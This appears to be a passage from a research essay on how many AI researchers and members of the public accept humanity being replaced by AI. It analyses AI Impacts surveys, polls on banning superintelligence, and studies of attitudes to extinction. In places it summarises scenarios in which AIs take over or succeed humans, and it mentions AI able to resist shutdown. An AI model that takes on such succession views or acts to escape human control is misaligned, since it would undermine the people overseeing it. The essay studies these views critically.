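The survey team also thinks that employees of frontier AI companies are probably underrepresented in the sample, because those companies have been publishing less at the six venues. The most striking reports of acceptance are about people at those companies, such as the researcher who told Samuel it was okay if humans did not survive. So even if AI Impacts had asked about replacement, it might have missed many of the people whose opinions will affect what gets built.

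### Two researchers who both answer 10%

Suppose two AI researchers, Leila and Oskar, both think there is a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity and a 90% chance that people will stay in charge and live well.

Leila is horrified because she wouldn't let her children cross a bridge with a 10% chance of collapsing, and she thinks her colleagues are taking that kind of risk with everybody's children. Oskar is content. He expects that any AI able to outlive humanity would be conscious and curious, and he thinks it would take good care of the universe.

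When AI Impacts asks how likely AI is to cause extinction or severe disempowerment, they both answer 10%. The question covers only the likelihood of that outcome, so Oskar's answer can't show that he wouldn't mind it.

Oskar and Leila give identical answers to the question about good and bad outcomes. AI Impacts gives extinction as an example of an extremely bad outcome, so both put their 10% there. Oskar can do this sincerely because the question is only about the impact on humanity. He thinks extinction would be bad for humanity but good for the universe.

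Evan Hubinger, who works on AI alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). He wrote this in support of a colleague who had just resigned and accused the AI companies of gambling with humanity's future. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance at 10% or more and calls that number absurdly high, according to a Czech news report, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

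People who accept replacement could give almost any estimate of the probability that AI will end humanity. Moravec cheerfully thought humanity was in its last century, so he might have answered close to 100%. Sutton said he would accept the end of humanity under certain conditions, but he might answer 1%, since he called warnings about AI doom overblown.

Low estimates of extinction risk are also ambiguous when they come from people who oppose replacement. A commenter on Hanania's essay pointed out that some optimistic forecasters probably expect governments to ban or restrict the technology. A researcher might put the risk at 2% because she thinks extinction would be so terrible that people will do whatever it takes to prevent it.

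The questions also combine extinction with "severe disempowerment", which covers very different futures. If a benevolent AI ruled the world forever and everyone lived in comfort, one researcher might count this as severe disempowerment and another might consider it good government. Their estimates would differ even if they expected the same events and felt the same way about them.

### Signs of acceptance in the other answers

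A mismatch in the 2023 figures could be a sign of hidden acceptance. When the question was worded most broadly, respondents on average gave AI a 16.2% chance of causing extinction or severe disempowerment, but they gave "extremely bad" outcomes only a 9% chance. If all of them thought severe disempowerment was extremely bad, the second number should be about as high as the first.

Perhaps some of them don't think so. A commenter on the blog post *ai impacts survey december 2023 edition* suggested that the survey's answers would be consistent if some people believed severe disempowerment was good. The commenter then realised that they had misread which questions the post was comparing, but the same idea could apply to this pair. Suppose that 14% of respondents thought there was a 50% chance that AI would take over and rule well. They would give 50% for disempowerment and perhaps 0% for extremely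 bad outcomes. That would lower the average for extremely bad outcomes by

$$0.14 \times 50 = 7 \text{ percentage points},$$

which is almost the whole gap.

Another possible explanation is the question format. When people divide 100% among several options, they tend to put something in each, which leaves less room for a very high number in any of them. Someone filling in a single blank can more easily write 90%. The median answer was 5% in both cases, so the gap comes mainly from people who gave high numbers, which fits this explanation.

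Other small changes of wording had even larger effects in the same survey. Respondents gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do all *tasks* better than humans by 2047, but all *occupations* only by 2116, though the two achievements are nearly the same. If wording can move a forecast by almost seventy years, it could easily move an average by seven points. To find out whether acceptance plays any part, researchers would have to ask the people whose two answers disagree what they meant.

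AI Impacts has also asked how much concern various AI scenarios deserve over the next thirty years, which sounds closer to a question about values. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 survey, 46% of respondents thought that powerful AI with the wrong goals deserved substantial or extreme concern. The other 54% may include some people who wouldn't mind such an AI taking over, but most of them may just think it's unlikely. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that in their 2023 version, a scenario could be concerning because it is likely or because it would be disastrous. Other worries may also seem more urgent to researchers. Only 3% of more than 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk as their main concern when a University College London team asked them an open question.

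Respondents' views on the speed of AI progress are no better as evidence of acceptance. AI Impacts asked which speed over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. In 2024, 34% chose a faster speed, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. A researcher may want faster progress for reasons unrelated to replacement, such as a cure for dementia, and Faggella wants to slow down even though he hopes AI will one day inherit the universe.

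A more recent poll has the same problem. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, the website Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and almost four in ten wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. They might want this because they reject replacement, or because they want it to go well.

### How a survey could measure acceptance

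To tell Leila from Oskar, a survey team would have to describe an outcome and ask what they thought of it. For example:

> Suppose that over the next two centuries people have fewer and fewer children, without anyone forcing them to, until no people are left. Conscious AI systems continue to exist. Would this be a catastrophe, a loss you could accept, or a good outcome?

Leila would choose "a catastrophe" and Oskar "a good outcome". A second question could be whether respondents would prevent this future if they could. This would distinguish people like Grace, the imaginary employee who would tolerate replacement, from people like Viktor, who would choose it.

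The team could then use AI Impacts' method of giving different versions of the question to random groups. One version could describe unconscious AI systems, and another could describe AI systems that kill people. If acceptance fell from 20% to 2% when the AI was unconscious, most people who accepted replacement would be doing so for the sake of the minds that came after us. If acceptance hardly changed, they might not care much who came next, or might not have read the question carefully.

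Some respondents would probably lie. An employee who tells a survey team that human extinction would be fine is taking a risk if her name ever leaks. Statisticians have a way around this. Each respondent tosses a coin in private. If it lands heads, she answers "yes" whatever she believes, and if it lands tails, she tells the truth. Nobody can then tell what any particular "yes" means, but the team can still estimate the overall share. If $\pi$ is the true share of people who accept replacement and $\lambda$ is the share who answer "yes", then

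$$\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\pi, \quad \text{so} \quad \pi = 2\lambda - 1.$$

If 53% answered "yes", the estimate would be that 6% accept replacement.

Protecting privacy this way makes the result less precise, because coin tosses determine half of the answers. With 1,580 respondents, as in the latest AI Impacts survey, the margin of error on that 6% would be about 5 percentage points, so the true share could be from 1% to 11%. A direct question would have a margin of only about 1 point, but it would underestimate acceptance if people weren't honest. The team could ask half of the respondents directly and use the coin with the other half, to see how much difference privacy makes.

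### What insiders have reported

No survey has measured how many AI researchers accept the replacement of humanity by AI, so the evidence is mostly what people in the field have seen and heard. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, told Vox that few people hold this view but that they have influential positions. That would explain why some other observers have conflicting impressions, because a newcomer who talks to engineers at parties could go weeks without meeting anyone who wants AI to replace humanity, while a reporter who interviews senior people could meet several.

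If Lanier is right, even a perfect survey could mislead. Suppose an AI company has 2,000 employees and 20 of them would welcome replacement. That's only 1%, but it would matter a lot if one of the 20 was the chief executive and another decided which goals to train into the company's AI. But Lanier is reporting what he has noticed, and people in influential posts are easier to notice. There could be just as many successionists among junior engineers whom nobody interviews.

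Andrew Critch, a computer scientist who works on the risk of extinction from AI, has described several types of successionism and given a forecast of 1 to 10%. The forecast is about humans in general, not a count of AI researchers. It is also very wide, since 1 to 10% of the world's roughly 8 billion people is 80 million to 800 million. His types help explain why people might hold the view, but they don't show how many do.

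Interviews let researchers explain their views, unlike survey questions that ask only for a percentage. Vael Gates interviewed AI researchers in 2022 about arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common worries were that power would become concentrated and that companies would make rapid progress in secret.

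People can have these worries whether or not they would accept replacement. Someone who would be glad to see AI replace humanity might still dread one company choosing which AI does. Unless an interviewer asks everyone directly, the number of people who volunteer that they would accept replacement is only a minimum, because others may agree without saying so.

A small survey can miss a minority view even if it asks the right question. If all 25 researchers in a random sample said they did not accept replacement, the true share who accept it could still be as high as about 11%. At that share, a sample of 25 would include none of them about 5% of the time ($0.89^{25}$).

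Field and colleagues found that academic researchers were more sceptical of explosive AI progress than researchers at the leading companies. The two groups may also disagree about which outcomes would be acceptable, so a future survey of mostly academics might not reflect the views of people at the companies.

The nonprofit Palisade Research has published a series of video interviews about superintelligence with current and former employees of the biggest AI companies. Several are frightened. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares humanity's chances of survival to a coin toss. But SMARTmania reports that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, that those who agreed were mainly people with something to say, and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. Samuel found people at ease with human extinction at a meeting about successors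 to humanity, so they were a selected group too, and neither group shows what most of their colleagues think.

This evidence shows that some AI researchers, including a few eminent ones, accept replacement, and that others find the idea appalling. It isn't enough to estimate what percentage accept it, or even to say confidently that the view is rare.

### Why the view might appeal to people who build AI

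Kulveit thinks successionism spreads because it relieves the pain of thinking about AI risk, which could be true whether 1% or 30% of researchers hold the view. He compares ideas to organisms that compete for room in people's heads, so the view could be comforting without anyone having designed it that way.

An engineer would find it painful to believe all at once that she is a good person, that her work is bringing superintelligence closer, and that superintelligence may kill everyone. She could resign, as Hubinger's colleague did. She could decide that her own job makes AI safer, the reason Nanda gives for staying at Google DeepMind. She could persuade herself that the danger is tiny. Or she could conclude that it wouldn't be so terrible if AI replaced us. Then she can keep her job and her high estimate of the risk, and may even feel that her work is heroic.

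If Kulveit is right, this kind of relief will most attract people who think the risk is high but can't bring themselves to stop building advanced AI. Researchers could test this by asking people about both risk and replacement, then checking whether acceptance is more common among those who build advanced AI and give extinction a high probability. Following the same people for several years would be a better test. If he is right, some of them should become frightened first and start to accept replacement later.

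Without such a test, it's hard to rule out the simpler explanation that people who already accept replacement are more willing to take the jobs. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 computer science graduates accept replacement. If 40% of them go to work on superintelligence, but only 10% of the other 950 do, the companies will hire 20 people who accept replacement and 95 who don't. About 17% of the new employees will accept it, compared with 5% of all the graduates, without anyone changing their mind or needing comfort.

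Kulveit's explanation also fits some people better than others. In the 1980s, long before any company was trying to build superintelligence, Moravec was cheerful about the prospect of humanity's last century. As a teenager, Yudkowsky put the Singularity ahead of humanity because he trusted a superintelligence to do what was right. Both were excited about AI from the start, and neither seems to have been looking for relief from a painful belief about it. The arguments that excited them still circulate among people who may like them for other reasons.

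The wish for relief may also lower survey estimates of extinction risk. Someone who can't bear the thought of extinction can feel better by deciding that the chance is 1% rather than 20%. A low estimate may be as comforting as believing that AI would be a worthy successor, and it is much easier to admit to.

### Does this count against the view?

A belief can be both comforting and true, as when a patient who badly wants her tumour to be benign turns out to be right. If the arguments for accepting replacement are bad, they must contain a mistake, such as assuming that an AI would be conscious or that we can speak for everyone else. Kulveit's account doesn't identify a mistake of this kind.

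But it does affect how much other people should be impressed that a researcher holds the view. Suppose that you have no idea whether the arguments for replacement are sound, so you give them a 50% chance. A calm and careful researcher would be convinced 20% of the time if they were sound and 5% of the time if they weren't. If you learn that she is convinced, you should raise your estimate to

$$\frac{0.20}{0.20 + 0.05} = 80\%.$$

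Now suppose she works on superintelligence and badly wants to feel better about it. She would be convinced 40% of the time if the arguments were sound and 30% of the time if they weren't. Learning that she is convinced should raise your estimate only to $0.40/0.70$, or about 57%. Her agreement is weaker evidence because she might well have agreed even if the arguments were unsound.

Researchers' stake in their work is also a reason not to treat a future survey as a vote. If 30% of AI researchers said they accepted replacement, they would know more than most people about how AI works, but many would also have a strong motive to think well of what they were building.

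Opponents of replacement also have motives that could bias them. Nearly everyone fears death and wants their children to live, and people would probably feel this way even if the universe would be better off without them. An advocate of worthy successors could say that this makes people too quick to reject his arguments. So if Kulveit's reasoning makes us trust the advocates less, similar reasoning should make us trust their opponents less, and we have to judge the arguments themselves.

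Engineers who would feel better if their AI were a worthy successor shouldn't be the only people who judge whether it is one. If they are wrong, they may help to build something that nobody can undo, whereas frightened opponents who are wrong may delay something wonderful until people change their minds. Medical researchers who invent a drug don't get to decide on their own that it's safe either, even when they are honest and turn out to be right.

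## What the public says about building superintelligence and being replaced

Pollsters have often asked the public whether companies should build superintelligence and whether AI might wipe out humanity, and most respondents want companies to hold back. Less is known about whether people would mind being succeeded by something better. One of the few direct questions about this comes from a 2017 online survey whose respondents aren't representative of the public.

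### Twelve futures on a website

Max Tegmark, the physicist who heard Page and Musk argue, put a questionnaire online to accompany his book *Life 3.0*. In *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017), he asked readers whether they wanted AI far beyond human level, who should be in control if it arrived, what a future civilisation should strive for, and which of the book's twelve futures they preferred.

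*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises the twelve scenarios. In one, humans and superintelligences live together peacefully, and in another, humans share the world with cyborgs and uploaded minds. In three others, an AI rules as a benevolent dictator, guides people while hiding from them, or keeps a few of them like animals in a zoo. In one, humans confine a superintelligence and use it, and in another, a single AI exists only to prevent the creation of a second. In three, nobody builds superintelligence, because a surveillance state prevents it, people return to simple technology, or humanity destroys itself first. In the last two, AIs replace humans. "Conquerors" get rid of us by a method we don't understand, while "Descendants" give us "a graceful exit" and make us view them as worthy heirs, much as parents are proud of a child who is cleverer than they are.

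The description of Descendants makes replacement sound very pleasant. The people in the story approve, so any respondent who objects has to imagine having changed their mind. The description leaves out whether the AIs won that approval honestly and whether they are conscious.

Asking for a favourite also means that, even with a perfect sample, the share choosing Descendants would leave out people who would accept replacement but prefer another future. Grace, the imaginary employee who would tolerate replacement, would probably pick one of the peaceful futures with humans in it, while Viktor, who wants AI to take over, might pick Descendants.

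Tegmark published the answers of the first 14,866 people to take his survey and promised regular updates. The sample was large, but it wasn't random. The Future of Life Institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018) explains that the institute posted the survey on its own website, where it was popular with readers. The respondents were people who already read about the future of AI and cared enough to fill in a form, so the results don't have the margin of error of 0.8 percentage points that a random sample of that size would have.

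A large number of replies doesn't solve this problem. In 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* collected more than two million postal replies, many from people on lists of car and telephone owners, and predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt. Roosevelt won 46 of the 48 states.

It isn't clear which way Tegmark's sample leaned, since people excited about superintelligence and people frightened of it both had a reason to take part. We therefore can't use the share who chose Descendants to estimate how many members of the public would choose it.

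### Polls on whether anyone should build it

Pollsters with representative samples have mostly asked about building powerful AI, and at first Americans were divided. In a survey that Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published in January 2019, 31% supported developing high-level machine intelligence and 27% opposed it, according to AI Impacts. They defined this as machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human, according to GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*. Such machines would be much weaker than superintelligence.

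26% of their respondents expected the outcome to be good, and 34% expected it to be bad. Since 31% supported development, at least 5% supported it without expecting a good outcome, so people's expectations don't reliably show what they want.

Later pollsters asked about more powerful machines and found clear majorities against building them, at least for now. The Sentience Institute, which researches attitudes to the moral status of AI and animals, repeatedly surveys US adults in its AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 2021 and 2023. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulating advanced AI, commissioned a poll in September 2023, which Vox covered in *AI that’s smarter than humans?* and PC Gamer covered in *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation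 to prevent super intelligent AI*. The institute ran another poll for its own *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

Campaigners and politicians have also sought polling data. The Future of Life Institute published its own poll as *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports a survey of voters by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar.

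| Poll | Date and sample | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS (Anthis and colleagues) | 2023, over 1,000 US adults in each round | Ban AI that is smarter than humans | 63% support |
| AI Policy Institute (Vox, PC Gamer) | September 2023, 1,118 Americans | Regulation should aim to prevent superintelligence | 63% agree, 16% disagree, 21% don't know |
| Future of Life Institute | 29 September to 5 October 2025, 2,000 US adults | Don't develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or don't develop it ever | 64% choose one or the other |
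| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026, 1,007 likely US voters | Companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it | 82% agree, 8% disagree, 10% not sure |
| Data for Progress (Common Dreams) | September 2026, more than 1,300 likely US voters | Ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI temporarily | 68% support, 25% oppose |

These majorities support different things. Someone who thinks companies shouldn't build superintelligence until they can control it may still want it built after that. The Future of Life Institute also asked about "expert-level" AI, which 57% of respondents didn't want under current conditions. That figure includes 40% who wanted to wait until it was proven controllable and safe, and 17% who wanted it never to be developed. So fewer than a third of these opponents ruled it out permanently.

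Someone who hopes that AI will eventually succeed us could also agree to wait, as Faggella does. Viktor might object to requiring that humans be able to control the AI, since he would refuse to keep humans in charge forever. But he could accept this requirement as a precaution while AI was unreliable.

The bill in the Data for Progress poll combines a pause and a ban. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, the pause would last until a federal regulator had set safety rules, while the ban would be permanent. A voter who liked only the pause might still support the bill. Common Dreams also describes the banned systems as able to both surpass human cognition and resist being shut down. Voters might feel differently about a superintelligence that didn't resist.

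### Opposition to conscious machines

In the 2023 AIMS survey, 69% of US adults supported banning *sentient* AI, meaning AI that can have good and bad experiences, compared with 63% who supported banning AI smarter than humans. Faggella and Sutton both hope that consciousness will outlast us in machines, and Faggella requires a worthy successor to be conscious. Most Americans would apparently ban building such a machine.

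People who support a ban on sentient AI aren't necessarily prejudiced against it. In the same year, 38% of adults supported legal rights for sentient AI. Since this and the 69% who supported a ban add up to more than 100%, some people probably want to ban sentient AI but would give it rights if it existed. This position is consistent and resembles Bengio's comparison with human cloning. Others may support the ban for the AI's sake, because they don't want companies to create something that can suffer and then put it to work.

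The survey also gives some evidence that opinion has changed. Anthis and colleagues asked new representative samples the same questions in 2021 and 2023, before and after ChatGPT's release, and found that people had become more opposed to building digital minds. The apparent jump from Zhang and Dafoe's 27% to the later majorities is much weaker evidence of a change, because those pollsters described different machines and policies.

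### When a ban wins and when it loses

In April 2023 the polling company YouGov gave random groups different versions of a question about pausing AI development for six months, to test whether arguments changed people's views. Among those given no arguments, 57% supported a pause. Support was 61% among those told that over 1,000 technology leaders had called for one, citing "profound risks to society and humanity", and 60% among those also told that critics thought this was exaggerated.

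Arguments made little difference, but support for a policy can depend heavily on the alternatives offered. In 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between pairs of policies, including a ban on AI more powerful than today's. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%.

A campaigner for a ban could accurately quote the first figure, and an AI company could accurately quote the second. The institute interprets the results more as a refusal to leave AI unregulated than as a demand for prohibition, which seems right. Its report calls the policy an "outright ban", but the version voters saw would have lasted only until research proved the systems safe, so a permanent ban might get less support.

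The large majorities for keeping AI under control come from a different question format, which asks people whether they agree with a statement. In the same survey, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. People tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, particularly when agreeing seems to have no downside. They might answer differently if told that an off switch would delay new cancer drugs by five years.

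Small differences in question wording and answer options can together change a poll's results substantially. The research organisation Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 US adults in April 2023 and estimated that 48% expected AI to do more good than harm. A Monmouth University poll three months earlier had put this at 9%. Public opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in three months. Monmouth had described AI as computers that can "think for themselves", which may have made people think of hostile robots. Rethink Priorities had also offered more options between good and harm, so people who leaned slightly towards good could say so.

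### Do 95% of Americans oppose a race?

In the Future of Life Institute's poll, only 5% of respondents wanted companies to develop superhuman AI "as quickly as possible". This doesn't by itself show that the other 95% of Americans oppose a race to superintelligence.

The 95% who didn't choose maximum speed don't necessarily oppose a race to build superintelligence. If 64% wanted to wait for proof of safety or never build it, and 5% wanted maximum speed, then the other 31% fell somewhere in between or had no opinion. Some of them may want companies to go fairly quickly, with a few rules. Someone who wants the United States to stay just ahead of China wants a race, but might not choose "as quickly as possible".

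Other pollsters have found far more support for rapid AI development by describing it differently. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which 2 in 10 voters preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China, and 8 in 10 preferred a careful approach. The question was about AI in general, included a reason to choose speed, and offered only two choices, with no moderate option.

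A minority of Americans think AI is advancing at about the right pace or too slowly. In the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 19% of US adults thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it was too slow. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which 27% said "about right" and 8% said "too slow".

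The difference between 21% and 35% may be a change of opinion between February and October, but it could also come from the answer options. Pew recorded 16% as not sure, while the three answers in the AP-NORC poll add up to 99%, which leaves almost nobody without an opinion. If AP-NORC didn't offer "not sure", people with no strong view probably chose "about right".

The reports agree much more closely on the share of people who think AI is moving too fast, which they put at 63% and 64%. Neither Pew nor AP-NORC campaigns about AI, which suggests that campaigning organisations haven't invented the public's unease. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) lists similar figures from two polls. In a 2023 poll by the AI Policy Institute, 72% preferred slowing AI down, and in a March 2026 poll by the market research company Ipsos, 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down.

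But a sponsor can influence what the public seems to want by choosing which questions to ask. Someone could think that AI is moving too fast and still reject a ban on superintelligence. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a September 2026 CBS News/YouGov poll in which most Americans wanted to slow AI down but very few wanted to stop it completely. That is compatible with majority support for the Sanders bill, because people could want medical AI to continue but superintelligence never to be built. Quoting either poll as an answer to the other's question would be misleading.

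Samples can also differ in ways that weighting doesn't fix. The AI Policy Institute recruited its 1,007 voters in 2026 from online panels that people choose to join, then weighted them by age, education, past vote and other traits. It reports a margin of error of 4.2 points, about the same as for a simple random sample of 540 people. Even this margin relies on the assumption that people who join panels have similar views to people with the same traits who don't join.

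It is unclear which generation dislikes AI more, because two surveys found opposite patterns. In the institute's survey, 73% of voters aged 65 or over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos in which 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 or over. The questions were different, so both results could be right.

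### Opposing superintelligence without fearing extinction

People can oppose superintelligence for reasons other than extinction. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who spoke to the Associated Press about its October poll, said his main concern was losing his job. He could picture self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night. He also mentioned the robots in *Terminator*, but said he didn't know where AI would end up and didn't really have any way to control it.

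Theusch sounds a little like Tomasz, the imaginary employee who thinks replacement is unstoppable and hates the idea. If a pollster asked Theusch whether AI would replace humans, he might say yes, but he might be thinking of truck drivers. The Future of Life Institute reports that respondents rated "replacement", "extinction" and concentration of power among the strongest reasons not to develop advanced AI. Most people probably take "replacement" by a machine to mean unemployment, so this result doesn't show that they had thought about AI succeeding the human species.

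In a 2023 Rethink Priorities poll, 51% supported a pause on some AI research, but only 22% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 50 years. So more than half of the pause's supporters did not think extinction was even moderately likely. People who expected extinction were more likely to support a pause. Women also favoured a pause more than men did, although they were more sceptical that AI would ever become more intelligent than people.

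Conversely, someone who believes that AI has a small chance of killing everyone might still want companies to build it because she has a disease that only AI seems likely to cure in time.

### How many people expect AI to destroy humanity

Rethink Priorities' poll also provides a baseline from before the current alarm. When respondents chose the most likely cause of human extinction from a list, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. Only 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years, and 72% said they worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects in daily life.

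A YouGov poll from the same month produced a much higher figure, with 44% of US adult citizens saying AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. YouGov's question had no time limit, so respondents could have been thinking of the distant future. YouGov also asked about each cause separately, so people could call both AI and nuclear war likely, while Rethink Priorities made them choose. Someone who thought both were likely, but nuclear war slightly more so, would count towards YouGov's 44% but not towards Rethink Priorities' 4%.

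YouGov also asked people how *concerned* they were about each cause. The answers to the two questions don't always match:

| Possible cause of human extinction | At least somewhat likely | At least somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 70% | 66% |
| World war | 67% | 66% |
| Act of God | 62% | 42% |
| AI | 44% | 46% |
| Global inability to have children | 36% | 31% |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 25% |

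At least 20% of respondents must think that an act of God is likely to end humanity but not be concerned about it. Some of them are probably religious people who are at peace with the end of the human race on Earth because they trust God with whatever comes afterwards.

If many Americans trusted AI in the same way, we might expect a similar gap between the two AI figures, but there isn't one. This is weak evidence that few of the public expect AI to end humanity and are comfortable with that. A small group of such people could still exist, because others who think extinction by AI is unlikely but are concerned anyway could offset them in the totals. The word "concerned" is also as ambiguous here as in the AI Impacts surveys, and Rethink Priorities adds that it might just mean the respondent feels anxious.

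Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* reports a Yahoo and YouGov poll of 1,770 US adults, held on 23–27 October 2025, in which 53% said it was somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. In the same poll, 61% said it was likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, so at least 14% must have said both.

These answers can be consistent, because a terrorist could use a fairly stupid AI to help make a deadly virus. But 63% also thought AI was likely to become so intellectually advanced that humans couldn't control it, which is harder to explain. At least 24% must have said both that this was likely and that AI was likely never to surpass us. They were probably unsure. If you have no idea whether it will rain tomorrow, you might agree that rain is somewhat likely and that a dry day is too. So it would be a mistake to report that 53% of Americans predict that superintelligence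 will kill them.

The same uncertainty makes recent figures vary. In September 2026 the research firm Public First polled 2,064 US adults for Politico, as reported in TheBlaze's *Poll* (2026). It found that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one, for a total of 63%. A few weeks later, the ABC poll found that only 33% saw a *high* risk of human extinction from AI. Most of the gap comes from whether a "moderate" risk counts, since 37% of Public First's respondents chose one of its two strongest answers.

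In the ABC poll, Americans were also much more likely to see a high risk of AI hacking computer systems (73%), eliminating many jobs (65%) or leaving people unable to make their own decisions without it (62%) than to see a high risk of extinction. The worry about being unable to decide without AI is close to a worry about humanity losing its leading role, though it doesn't involve killing. Nearly twice as many people saw a high risk of this as of extinction.

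### Opinion outside the United States

Most of these polls were American, but Public First surveyed adults in the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian news report, gives the results. Respondents chose between pausing AI development because AI is already good enough and continuing it for "significant benefits". Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, and support for continuing ranged from 30% to 40%.

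News outlets have made these numbers sound more dramatic. Digi24 writes that a majority of adults want a pause, though most of the figures it reports are 50% or lower. TheBlaze describes the opposite option as letting development continue "unabated", which leaves out the benefits and makes the people who chose it sound reckless.

More than half of respondents in each country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Americans were more likely than people elsewhere to think this almost certain, at 17% compared with an average of 12% across the six countries, according to the Ukrainian news site Irtafax. Public First conducted the poll just after a well-publicised series of warnings from AI company employees, so respondents may have been more worried than usual.

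Swedes have given answers as puzzling as those in the Yahoo poll. *When Will AI Transform Society?* is based on a random sample, which is better than an opt-in panel, although only about a quarter of the 4,046 people invited in 2024 completed the survey. Among respondents, 33.9% expected AI to lead to superintelligent machines beyond human control, but only 28.4% expected computers and robots to be able to do every kind of job as well as humans. A machine that outperforms us at everything should be able to do our jobs, so we would expect the second figure to be at least as high as the first. Respondents may have pictured superintelligence as a brilliant mind in a computer, but thought that doing every job would require a robot that can fix a leaking pipe.

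The same survey also suggests that many people see both danger and benefit in AI. The researchers sorted respondents into groups with similar answers. In one group, about 42% of the sample, most people expected uncontrollable superintelligence, and about 80% of them also expected AI to bring major medical breakthroughs.

People outside the rich West may be more enthusiastic about AI. Gallup found that more adults had positive than negative feelings about it in 34 of the 37 countries polled (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). But someone who likes using a chatbot may still object to a machine that could take over the world. Pollsters would have to describe superintelligence and ask people about it to find out whether opposition is global.

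### How bad people think extinction would be

Polls about the *risk* of extinction don't show why people would mind it. The psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber studied this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), a set of experiments with 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. They adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared three outcomes:

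1. There is no catastrophe.
2. A catastrophe kills most people, but the survivors can rebuild.
3. A catastrophe kills everyone.

The third outcome is obviously the worst. Parfit asked whether the difference between the first and second outcomes is greater than the difference between the second and third. He thought losing the last survivors would be by far the greater loss, because it would also prevent all future generations from existing.

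Most participants disagreed. They thought extinction was bad and that people should prevent it, but they saw a bigger difference between no catastrophe and one that killed most people than between that catastrophe and extinction. Schubert, Caviola and Faber concluded that participants were thinking mainly of the victims' suffering and death. If so, much of the fear of extinction in opinion polls may be a fear of being killed, which doesn't show how people would feel about a replacement in which nobody dies early.

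In another version of the experiment, the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, and more participants judged that losing all of humanity would be uniquely bad. With less death and suffering to think about, they seem to have paid more attention to the future that would be lost. This suggests that the public would not necessarily accept the end of humanity just because it was painless. But the participants were imagining a disaster that nobody had chosen and that left no successors, whereas advocates of succession imagine people willingly giving way to brilliant successors.

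People were most inclined to see extinction as uniquely bad when they were told that any survivors would go on to build a wonderful future, so lay people do care how good the future would be. Faggella could cite this as support, since he promises a future better than any humans could have. Panickssery could reply that people cared about this future because their own descendants would be living in it. We can't tell from the experiments which interpretation is right, because in every version either humans survived or nobody did.

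### Would people accept a better successor?

None of the representative polls described here asked people whether they would accept being succeeded by AI that was wiser, kinder or happier than they are. The closest evidence comes from polls in which majorities favored human control of AI. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. This suggests opposition to any form of succession, including one in which people live well under AI leadership.

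But the respondents may have been thinking of today's AI, which makes mistakes and belongs to large companies, and they might answer differently about an AI they trusted. Even Scott Alexander, who defends some handovers to aligned AIs, could tell a pollster that today's AI should stay under control. To find out whether people value control for its own sake, a pollster would have to ask them to suppose that the AI was trustworthy. Many would find this hard, and some would reject the question.

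US voters were almost evenly split on a quotation from Marc Andreessen that calls AI possibly the best thing civilisation has created and its spread a moral obligation to our children. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, 32% agreed with it and 31% disagreed. The quotation doesn't mention replacing humans, and it presents AI as good for our children, so someone who agreed with it could still be horrified by the idea that AI should take those children's place.

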